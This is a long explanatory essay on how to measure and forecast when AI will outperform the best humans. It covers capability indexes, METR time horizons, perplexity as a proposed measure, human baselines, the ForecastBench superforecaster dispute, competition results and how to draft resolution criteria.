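Model B took both benchmarks, so its scores can be used to place them on the same scale. Its 95% on the easy benchmark puts its ability at 3. A system one unit below a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 27%, which is what Model B got on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 4. Model C's 73% on the hard benchmark then gives it an ability of 5, four units above Model A.

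The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Its formula is performance = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the S-shaped function above, C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The version that Epoch AI describes fits all these values at once to 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores need a correction before fitting, because guessing alone earns some marks. In a related analysis, Epoch AI subtracted the guessing rate and rescaled the rest, so a raw score of 40% on a four-choice test with a maximum achievable score of 100% would count as (40 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 20%.

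The formula doesn't fix the zero or the size of a unit. For example, adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150, so a point is one-twentieth of the difference between them. On an earlier version of the scale, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier advanced about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That difference is about 12 points on the current scale.

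Claude Fable 5 has the highest score that Epoch AI lists up to early August 2026, at 162.5. Its 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 includes the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1), so the order of these four is uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models were released in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

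Anthropic calculates an internal version of the index, and its numbers are easy to mistake for Epoch AI's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's data, reports internal scores of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 186.3 for an unreleased Anthropic model from November. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's as publicly available, which may explain some of Fable 5.2's lead. The two versions mostly agree to within about two points on models from 2024 and early 2025. But Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's version and 162.5 on Epoch AI's, a difference equal to about half a year's progress.

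Each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at its medium setting are 20 points apart. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they scored 7% and 87%, so the odds of success rose from about 0.075 to 6.7, a factor of about 90. On FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems, they scored 1% and 25%, a factor of about 30 in the odds. Readers can use such figures to translate a future index score into expected results, but only for the benchmarks in the index.

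### Putting a person on the index

A person could get an ECI score by taking several of the benchmarks that AI models take, under the same conditions. The score would be easy to calculate, but it might not reflect the person's ability.

A specialist might take the two benchmarks from the example, with the same number of questions in each. She answers 73% of the easy questions correctly, because some concern subjects she never studied, and 50% of the hard ones, because half fall within her own field. Her easy score implies an ability of 1 and her hard score implies 4. When all the slopes are equal, the best-fitting ability depends only on the total number of correct answers, so she ends up at about 3, the same as Model B. But Model B got 95% on the easy questions and 27% on the hard ones, so a score of 3 would predict neither of her results.

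The model fits AI systems better because they mostly find the same things hard. Developers train them on similar data with similar methods. If people and machines find different questions hard, as Epoch AI observed with olympiad problems, a single difficulty value for each benchmark can't be right for both.

Even if the curve did fit people, finding the best human score would require a lot of testing. The benchmarks cover subjects such as advanced mathematics, programming and science, and few people could attempt more than a handful. A topologist's result on a set of topology problems would put her high on the scale but provide no information about her programming. To find the highest θ of any living person, someone would have to recruit broadly gifted people and pay them to take weeks of tests. Nobody knows whether the best human is at 120 or 220, so a forecast that AI will pass 180 points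 isn't a forecast that it will pass the best human.

### METR's time horizon

METR's scale has people in it from the start. The organisation pays people with relevant skills to do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task in human time:

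P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of the human time t as the difficulty and β as the slope. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the curve passes through 50%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours at 50% reliability and a slope of 1. It succeeds at 88% of half-hour tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is 46 minutes at 80% reliability and five minutes at 99%. All three horizons describe the same agent, so saying that it "does tasks that take a person two hours" conveys little without the success rate.

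Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 had 25 times GPT-4's horizon, and GPT-4 had 36 times GPT-3's. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or about one every six months. Newer agents succeed at most of the tasks that METR can afford to time, which makes their horizons hard to estimate. If the longest tasks take people 16 hours and an agent passes 80% of them, its 50% horizon is longer than any task tested. The estimate would be 42 hours if the log-odds of success fall by 1 with each doubling of task length, and 109 hours if they fall by 0.5. A forecaster who sets a threshold in this range needs to decide whether METR's central estimate is enough or whether the whole error range must exceed it.

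METR warns that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. An agent may finish a two-hour task in five minutes. It also notes that the people who set the times were usually new to the code, and a regular member of the project might need a fraction of the time. The tasks also have clear goals and results that a computer can usually check, so horizons for other kinds of work may be much longer or shorter.

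For other reasons too, an agent with a horizon of N hours may not be smarter than the person who took N hours. The agent fails half the time at tasks the person finished. Length is also only loosely related to difficulty. Labelling 3,000 photographs takes days, while a great mathematician may spot the flaw in a proof in ten minutes. In a typical set of tasks, the long ones need more specialised knowledge as well as more time, so the horizon mixes persistence with knowledge and reasoning. The human times also come from qualified people rather than the best in the world, so the scale has no separate place for someone who could do the task in 20 minutes.

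Equal steps are easier to interpret on a scale of task length than on an index, because each doubling means tasks that take people twice as long. But it's unclear whether going from one minute to two is the same gain in ability as going from one month to two. Month-long tasks, unlike two-minute ones, require choosing what to do next and noticing mistakes made in the first week.

### Perplexity

Perplexity requires no set of tasks. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next.

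Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.15, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that number, or 3.16, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

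*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argued that AI developers should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Pachocki thinks that models' intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that the later stages of training mostly harness it. He published OpenAI's own measurements, which *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) describes more fully what he associated with each level. The third column below gives the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

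| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | effective step-by-step reasoning |
| a 2026 model | about 0.76 | 47% | solving long-open mathematical problems |
| expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | unknown, but "further transformative capabilities" |

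A developer can measure perplexity before the rest of training begins, and it doesn't saturate as quickly as a benchmark. Nobody has to guess in advance which abilities will appear. But perplexity values were linked to abilities only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value. The figures for 0.68 to 0.70 are extrapolated from a handful of models.

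People can, in principle, be placed on this scale. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the predictability of English by asking people to guess the next letter. Even the small language models of around 2020 were better than people at predicting tokens. By this measure, AI became "smarter than any individual human" years before it could reliably do arithmetic, so better text prediction is evidently not what anyone means by the phrase.

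Whether equal steps in loss mean anything depends on the lowest loss possible, which nobody knows. This floor exists because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle. If the floor for OpenAI's data were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove 13%. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown and that small reductions near it might bring large gains in ability.

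Loss-per-token figures from different companies aren't comparable without adjustment. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one model divides 1,000 words into 1,300 tokens and averages 0.76 per token, while another divides them into 1,900 tokens and averages 0.52. Both have a total loss of 988 and predict the text equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. The models must also be tested on the same text. Fable 5.2's published loss is 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761. Token counts alone could explain that gap only if Anthropic used more than three times as many tokens, so most of it probably comes from different test data.

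### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised Pachocki for publishing the figures, released Anthropic's own, and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection was that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. The charts show how much this omits. The capability scores below, which 机器之心 reports, are from Anthropic's version of the index.

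| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their capability scores are 22 points apart, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. Ranking models by perplexity can therefore put even two models from the same company in the wrong order.

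Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast the ECI scores of reasoning models rise when the perplexity of the underlying model stays the same. They rose about half as fast as the scores of the open-weight frontier as a whole, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The estimate changed little whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, but the ratio may have been even higher for OpenAI's models from 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Their ECI scores rose from 126 to 153 over the same period.

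In 2026 the pattern reversed. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of the year, without a similar acceleration in ECI scores. A forecaster who had used the earlier data to fit a curve from loss to capability would have predicted too little progress before 2026 and might have predicted too much afterwards.

Kaplan's other objections matter more for regulation than for forecasting, but one affects any question that resolves on perplexity. A company can make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it ends the first stage of training, because customers never see the number. To look worse on a capability index, it would have to release a worse product or lie. Davidmanheim, who has his own objections to the proposal, thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, though he agrees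 that deliberate sabotage would be easy. Companies have little reason to do this unless they have a limit to stay under, but if the industry adopts such limits, forecasts of loss will partly be forecasts of how companies report it.

The best argument for perplexity is that within a single design and training method, lower loss usually means a more able model. But *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves, for a class of language models, that if a model predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it gets wrong despite giving it very low perplexity. The proof doesn't show that such sequences are common in ordinary text. Kaplan's table is stronger evidence against using perplexity to measure finished systems.

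### The missing y-axis

Some critics argued in 2026 that general capability has no good y-axis. They accept that a higher score usually indicates a better system, but deny that the distance between scores has any meaning. In their view, a chart of scores over time therefore can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

Three models released a year apart with ECI scores of 130, 140 and 150 would show steady progress on the index. If the middle model's score on the mock-AIME problems above falls where the index predicts, the three get about 7%, 42% and 87%, and progress speeds up slightly, from 35 percentage points a year to 45. Expressed as odds, the results are 0.075, 0.71 and 6.7. The second year's gain is then nearly ten times the first, though the models rank in the same order on all three scales.

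Choosing among the charts requires knowing what the scores are for, because no single spacing of the scale suits every task. For a system that tries to cure a disease, going from zero successes in a hundred attempts to one matters more than going from 50 to 51. A system that drives a bus is useless at 90% reliability but may be very valuable at 99.9999%.

The reply is that most benchmark scores share a common factor. If scores on forty benchmarks all rise together, the distance between two models is informative because it predicts how much they will differ on a forty-first. Average benchmark scores also rise almost in a straight line with how well models compress text, at least among models trained in similar ways. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea. Some of its methods first predict a model's position on the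 main common factor, then use that to predict its performance as an agent. The paper tests these methods on past data.

Agreement between scales built in different ways is further evidence. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The spacing of both scales is unlikely to have created an acceleration in the same year by chance. But the two accelerations differ in size, and OpenAI's perplexity shows no acceleration in 2024.

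The critics are therefore right that no distance is uniquely correct, but distances are still useful. A 10-point lead on the ECI is a compact prediction about benchmark results. It doesn't measure how much smarter one system is than another, just as a 200-point rating gap between chess players doesn't measure how much better one of them understands the game. The critics' point hardly matters for a claim about "any individual human", because that claim only requires the system to rank above each person. Testing it requires each person's position on the scale, which is missing.

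### Thresholds a forecaster can use

A threshold that refers to a named model is easy to settle. "By the end of 2027, Epoch AI will list a publicly available model at least 30 points above GPT-5" requires a score of 180 or more, which anyone can look up. At 14 points a year from Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, the frontier would reach 180 around September 2027. A forecaster who mistakenly used Anthropic's figure of 179.4 for Fable 5.2 would think the frontier was already within 0.6 points of the threshold. Epoch AI also revises old scores when it adds new results, and GPT-4.5 has moved from 136.5 to 137.6 since the version of the index with 147 models. GPT-5 is a good reference point because its score is fixed at 150 by definition.

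The same can be done with the other scales, but none of them gives the position of the best human.

| Scale | A threshold that is easy to settle | What a threshold at the best human would need |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 30 points above GPT-5 | top people's results on many of the same benchmarks, and evidence that one ability value fits them |
| METR's time horizon | eight times GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks | the best people's success rates and times, on far more kinds of work |
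| Log-perplexity | 0.70 or lower on the data OpenAI used in November 2026, if OpenAI publishes it | a reason to treat text prediction as intelligence |
| IQ | more correct answers than a named model on an unpublished test | norms for the very top, and evidence that the test measures the same ability in machines |

A forecaster can still use the scales as evidence about when AI will have a higher composite score than every person, provided that she states how she gets from one to the other. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that the ECI frontier will reach 180 by the end of 2027. If it does, she thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will outscore every person by then, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31%. Someone who agrees with her about the index but replaces the 40% with 80% gets 59%. Epoch AI's data can help them estimate the 70%, but only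 measurements of people can narrow their disagreement over the 40%.

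## Measuring the best humans

Nobody can test eight billion people, so a forecast about "any individual human" has to rely on a sample. A tester can use the sample's best score as the human standard, but this sets the standard too low. The tester can instead estimate how much higher the best person in the world would score, but that estimate depends on a guess about people nobody has tested.

### The best of a sample

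Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that IQ scores use. If Φ(x) is the share of the population that scores below x, the chance that all n people in a random sample score below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. We can use this to calculate the average best score for a sample of any size. The last column below shows the results for a test out of 100 marks, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

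| People | Best score, in standard deviations above average | Marks out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| best of 20 | 1.9 | 69 |
| best of 100 | 2.5 | 75 |
| best of 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 |
| one person in eight billion | 6.3 | 113 |

An AI that scores 80 marks, three standard deviations above the human average, would usually beat everyone in a sample of 100 people. If scores are normally distributed, about 0.13% of people would score higher than the AI, which is nearly 11 million in a population of eight billion.

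The last row gives an impossible score because the test's hardest questions are far too easy to measure the best person. Test makers rarely include a question that only one person in a million can answer, since it wouldn't help them rank students or job applicants. They also couldn't tell how hard it was, because probably nobody in a trial group of a few thousand would get it right.

The figure of 6.3 is also unreliable because, as with the top of the IQ scale, no sample is large enough to check the curve that far out. Training alone can put the best person far above what the curve predicts. Suppose one person in a thousand is a specialist, the average specialist scores five standard deviations above the public average, and specialists vary as much as everyone else. The best of the world's eight million specialists would then be about 10 standard deviations above the public average. A random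 sample of 100 people has a 90% chance of containing no specialists, so its scores would probably not reveal this. For other skills, the curve may put the best person too high because of physical limits, such as the limit human nerves place on reaction speed.

Luck also inflates the best score in a sample. If ability accounts for 80% of the variation in scores, someone who came top of 100 people with a score 2.5 standard deviations above average should expect to score only about 2.0 above average on a retest.

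Testing ten people who have each outperformed thousands of rivals costs less than testing a thousand people chosen at random, and it gives a more accurate estimate of the human limit.

### Building a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI, under stated conditions. One test can have several very different baselines. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou et al., 2023) is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and averaged more than half an hour per question. Guessing would get 25%. An AI that scored 50% would be well above the non-expert baseline but well below the expert one. Neither baseline shows how the best individual would do on the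 whole test, because the experts answered questions only in their own fields.

The time limit can determine whether humans or AI agents score higher on a test. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a forecaster still has to specify how much time the best human gets.

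Several other choices affect the human score.

| Choice | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Pay | people who earn a fixed amount per answer do best by hurrying, while a bonus for correct answers rewards care |
| Tools | a programmer without her usual software is slower than she would be at work |
| Practice | newcomers lose marks by misreading the instructions, while developers may have trained the AI on similar tasks |
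| Individuals or teams | a group's median answer is usually better than most of its members' answers |
| Use of AI | the score of someone who consults an AI is partly the AI's |
| Age of the data | people may have learned better methods since the test |

The rule against using AI is hard to enforce. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that between 33% and 46% of the online workers they hired to summarise texts had used a language model.

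Published evaluations often don't describe their human baselines well enough for readers to judge them. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and applied it to 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that test AI models on images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. For the other 48, readers can't tell whether people got questions wrong because the questions were hard or because they had too little time.

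*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and any differences between their test and the AI's. If the human figure is neither the mean nor the same measure as the AI's, developers should explain why. A mean can't settle a claim about "any individual human", because that requires the best person's score.

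### The ForecastBench dispute

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with some of the best human forecasters. Later that month Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute had already acknowledged some of the weaknesses Good Judgment pointed out.

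Participants in ForecastBench estimate the probabilities of future events, so nobody can have seen the answers. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from public statistics, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

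The human scores in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) date from July 2024. Each of the 39 superforecasters received 20 of 200 questions and had nine days to answer them. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer extra questions. Questions got about eight forecasts each on average, but some got only three. The benchmark scored the median forecast for each question, and did the same for 500 members of the public, who each spent an hour on 20 questions. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best AI model.

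#### Comparing answers to different questions

The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. Suppose superforecasters and an old model answered the same dataset questions in 2024 and scored 0.10 and 0.13. In 2026 the old model and a new one answer another set and score 0.18 and 0.14. The old model's score is 0.05 worse than in 2024, so the institute treats the 2026 questions as 0.05 harder and adjusts the new model's score to 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09. The new model therefore ranks above the superforecasters, who scored 0.10. The adjustment is right only if the 2026 questions would also have been 0.05 harder for people.

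For market questions, the difficulty is the error of the market's own forecast. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger put the superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, at 0.101 in autumn 2025. They acknowledged that the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had no questions in common and that the comparison was "fully extrapolated" through other models.

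In March 2026 the institute switched to the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds reported scores of 70.6 for the superforecasters and 67.9 for the best AI systems in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The new scale didn't change the ranking, but it moved the projected date of parity from March to May 2027, because a trend that is linear on one scale isn't linear on the other.

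By July a system from Cassi AI, which searches for information and combines forecasts from several models, had almost closed the gap. The institute tested whether the system's overall score differed from the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show at least as large a gap in that direction 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters.

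A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since a small or noisy test can also miss a real difference. The institute was careful to say only that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment objected that AI systems keep improving while the human score is a snapshot of people "working largely alone, with minimal updating". It cited a randomised trial in which teams of forecasters did better than individuals. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company noted that it normally assigns at least 16 superforecasters to a question, twice the benchmark's average, and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives.

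"Largely alone" is an exaggeration, given the discussion stage that Karger and colleagues describe. But the main objection is sound, because a larger team with more time would probably have done better. Matching the 2024 group therefore doesn't mean matching the best that superforecasters can do.

The company also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. GPT-4.5 did have this problem, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), shows that copying can't explain Cassi's result. On the index in August, a forecaster who repeated the price in the instructions would have scored 70.9 on market questions, and one who looked up the latest price on the day forecasts were due would have scored 72.3. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. The superforecasters had also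 seen market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked "about right".

Dominus found a more serious weakness in the human data. The superforecasters' market score rests on only 57 resolved questions, and no AI in the comparison answered any of them. On those questions, the superforecasters beat the market's Brier score by 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on the questions it answered, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the two could easily be wrong.

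The published human score also changes even when nobody has made a new forecast. On market questions, it fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the scale depends on the average difficulty of all the questions so far. Anyone who compared April's human score with Cassi's August score of 76.6 would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters were still well ahead.

Selection also favours the AI side, because the best of several hundred AI entries was probably lucky as well as good, whereas the superforecasters had one entry. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who expected an AI to pass the human score sooner or later "by chance". Dominus considers it fair to test Cassi without correcting for this, because the institute had already named the system. But the institute named it because of its position on the leaderboard, which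 rested on much of the same data.

Good Judgment's evidence that superforecasters outperform AI is thin. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI did about as well as the market, and reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The US central bank schedules only eight such decisions a year. The company also hasn't found AI equal to superforecasters in its work for clients, but describes that sample as small.

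#### Results from Metaculus

Metaculus has run a fairer comparison, in which its professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored 20 points per question below a team of Pros. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026, on 99 shared questions, the bots were 1.25 points behind, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the gap that summer at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from zero.

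The individual rankings favour people more. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These rankings use total points, which penalises anyone who skips questions. One bot answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions but had a higher average score than six of the ten Pros. Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the comparison between teams.

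The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone. In spring 2026, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. He also notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the "human" scores in 2026 probably include help from AI.

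The different results support different versions of "better than the best forecasters".

| Human opponent | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Median of about eight superforecasters per question, July 2024 | roughly equal, after adjustment | AI has matched a small group's forecasts from 2024 |
| A large current team that discusses and updates | no direct test on the same questions | neither side's claim to be ahead |
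| Median of ten Pros, summer 2026 | too close to separate | the best bots together are about as good as a team of Pros |
| Each of ten Pros, summer 2026 | four finished above every bot | AI is not yet better than every individual forecaster |

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The team results support "equal", but "beat" would require a lead that lasts through a second season. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

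A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 article objected that it was unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd. A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so an AI could lose to the group and still beat most superforecasters individually. ForecastBench can't show whether it would beat the best of them, because each person answered too few questions.

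AI might also match the best human forecasters without ever clearly surpassing them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much depends on chance and people are already near the limit. If they are right, the best people and the best machines will keep getting similar scores on this task because neither has much room to improve. A few more seasons of shared questions should show whether the bots keep improving.

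### Competitions as a substitute

The winning score in an open competition is usually a better estimate of the human limit than the best score among paid volunteers. Open competitions attract skilled people who want to win and practise for months, and everyone competes under the same rules and time limit.

Competitions can still run out of hard questions. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The two systems therefore tied with the best contestants, which is enough for the best-specialist reading on this one task but not for a claim that AI is "smarter"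 than those seven. If the contestants' abilities were normally distributed, a perfect score would show only that someone was at least 2.3 standard deviations above the group's average.

In the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for teams of three university students, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The system beat a whole team, but by only one problem, and nobody knows how many more it could have solved.

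The olympiad is for school students, and the ICPC excludes people who have left university or have already competed in two finals, so research mathematicians and professional programmers didn't compete. The Metaculus Cup has no such rule, but the Metaculus prize pool for autumn 2026 is only $5,000, and someone who can reliably out-forecast the market may prefer to work for a hedge fund.

Competitions cover only a small part of what people do. Organisers need tasks that fit into a few hours or a season and that judges can mark consistently. Mathematics and programming meet these requirements much better than running a hospital ward or bringing up a child. Most jobs have no world championship, so a forecaster who wants to include them has to pay for a baseline or accept a lower standard, such as the performance of experienced professionals.

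The other difficulty is that different people win different competitions. If the winners really were the best, an AI that beats their combined total would also outscore any single person who could have entered. An AI that falls short of that total, like the one in the earlier three-task example, may still outscore every individual, but the only way to find out is to give the same people all of the tasks.

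## Writing resolution criteria that can be settled

After choosing the tasks and finding out how well the best people do on them, a forecaster has to write rules that a stranger could apply years later. People have written such rules for questions and bets about human-level AI since at least 2002, and the same faults keep recurring. The table lists the drafting steps in order and the failure each one prevents.

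| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the system and its working conditions | Someone adds up the best results of several systems |
| 2. Name the tasks, or the way of drawing them | Each side picks convenient tasks afterwards |
| 3. Name the human standard | "Human level" slides between an average adult and a champion |
| 4. Set the pass mark and the number of attempts | One lucky success or one slip decides the matter |
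| 5. Say which date counts: built, tested or announced | A system passes before the deadline, but its maker announces it afterwards |
| 6. Name the resolver and a substitute | The resolver closes down or has money at stake |
| 7. Say what happens if nobody runs the test | The question stays open although AI could pass |
| 8. Set rules for ambiguity and later changes | The parties argue about the wording once one of them is losing |

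### Stuck on an Atari game

In the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when a single, unified software system would first meet four criteria, all meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

| Criterion | What the system must do | Model that Mollick credits |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | reliably pass a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | GPT-4.5 |
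| Winograd schemas | get 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | reach the 75th percentile of students on this US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten such exams | GPT-4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | learn this 1984 Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | none |

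In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

But Mollick credited three different models, and the question requires one system to do everything. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against a similar mistake. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and GPT-6 Astra then formalised the proof, so the discovery is not evidence of what Astra can do. Yet the article's table cites results from earlier GPT models as evidence for Astra on Turing's test.

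The individual claims are also doubtful. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set that the question gives as an example. Only OpenAI knows how many SAT papers were in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4.5's result came from five-minute conversations, in which judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Metaculus's administrators read the Loebner criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to identify the machine, so five minutes with members of the public may not count.

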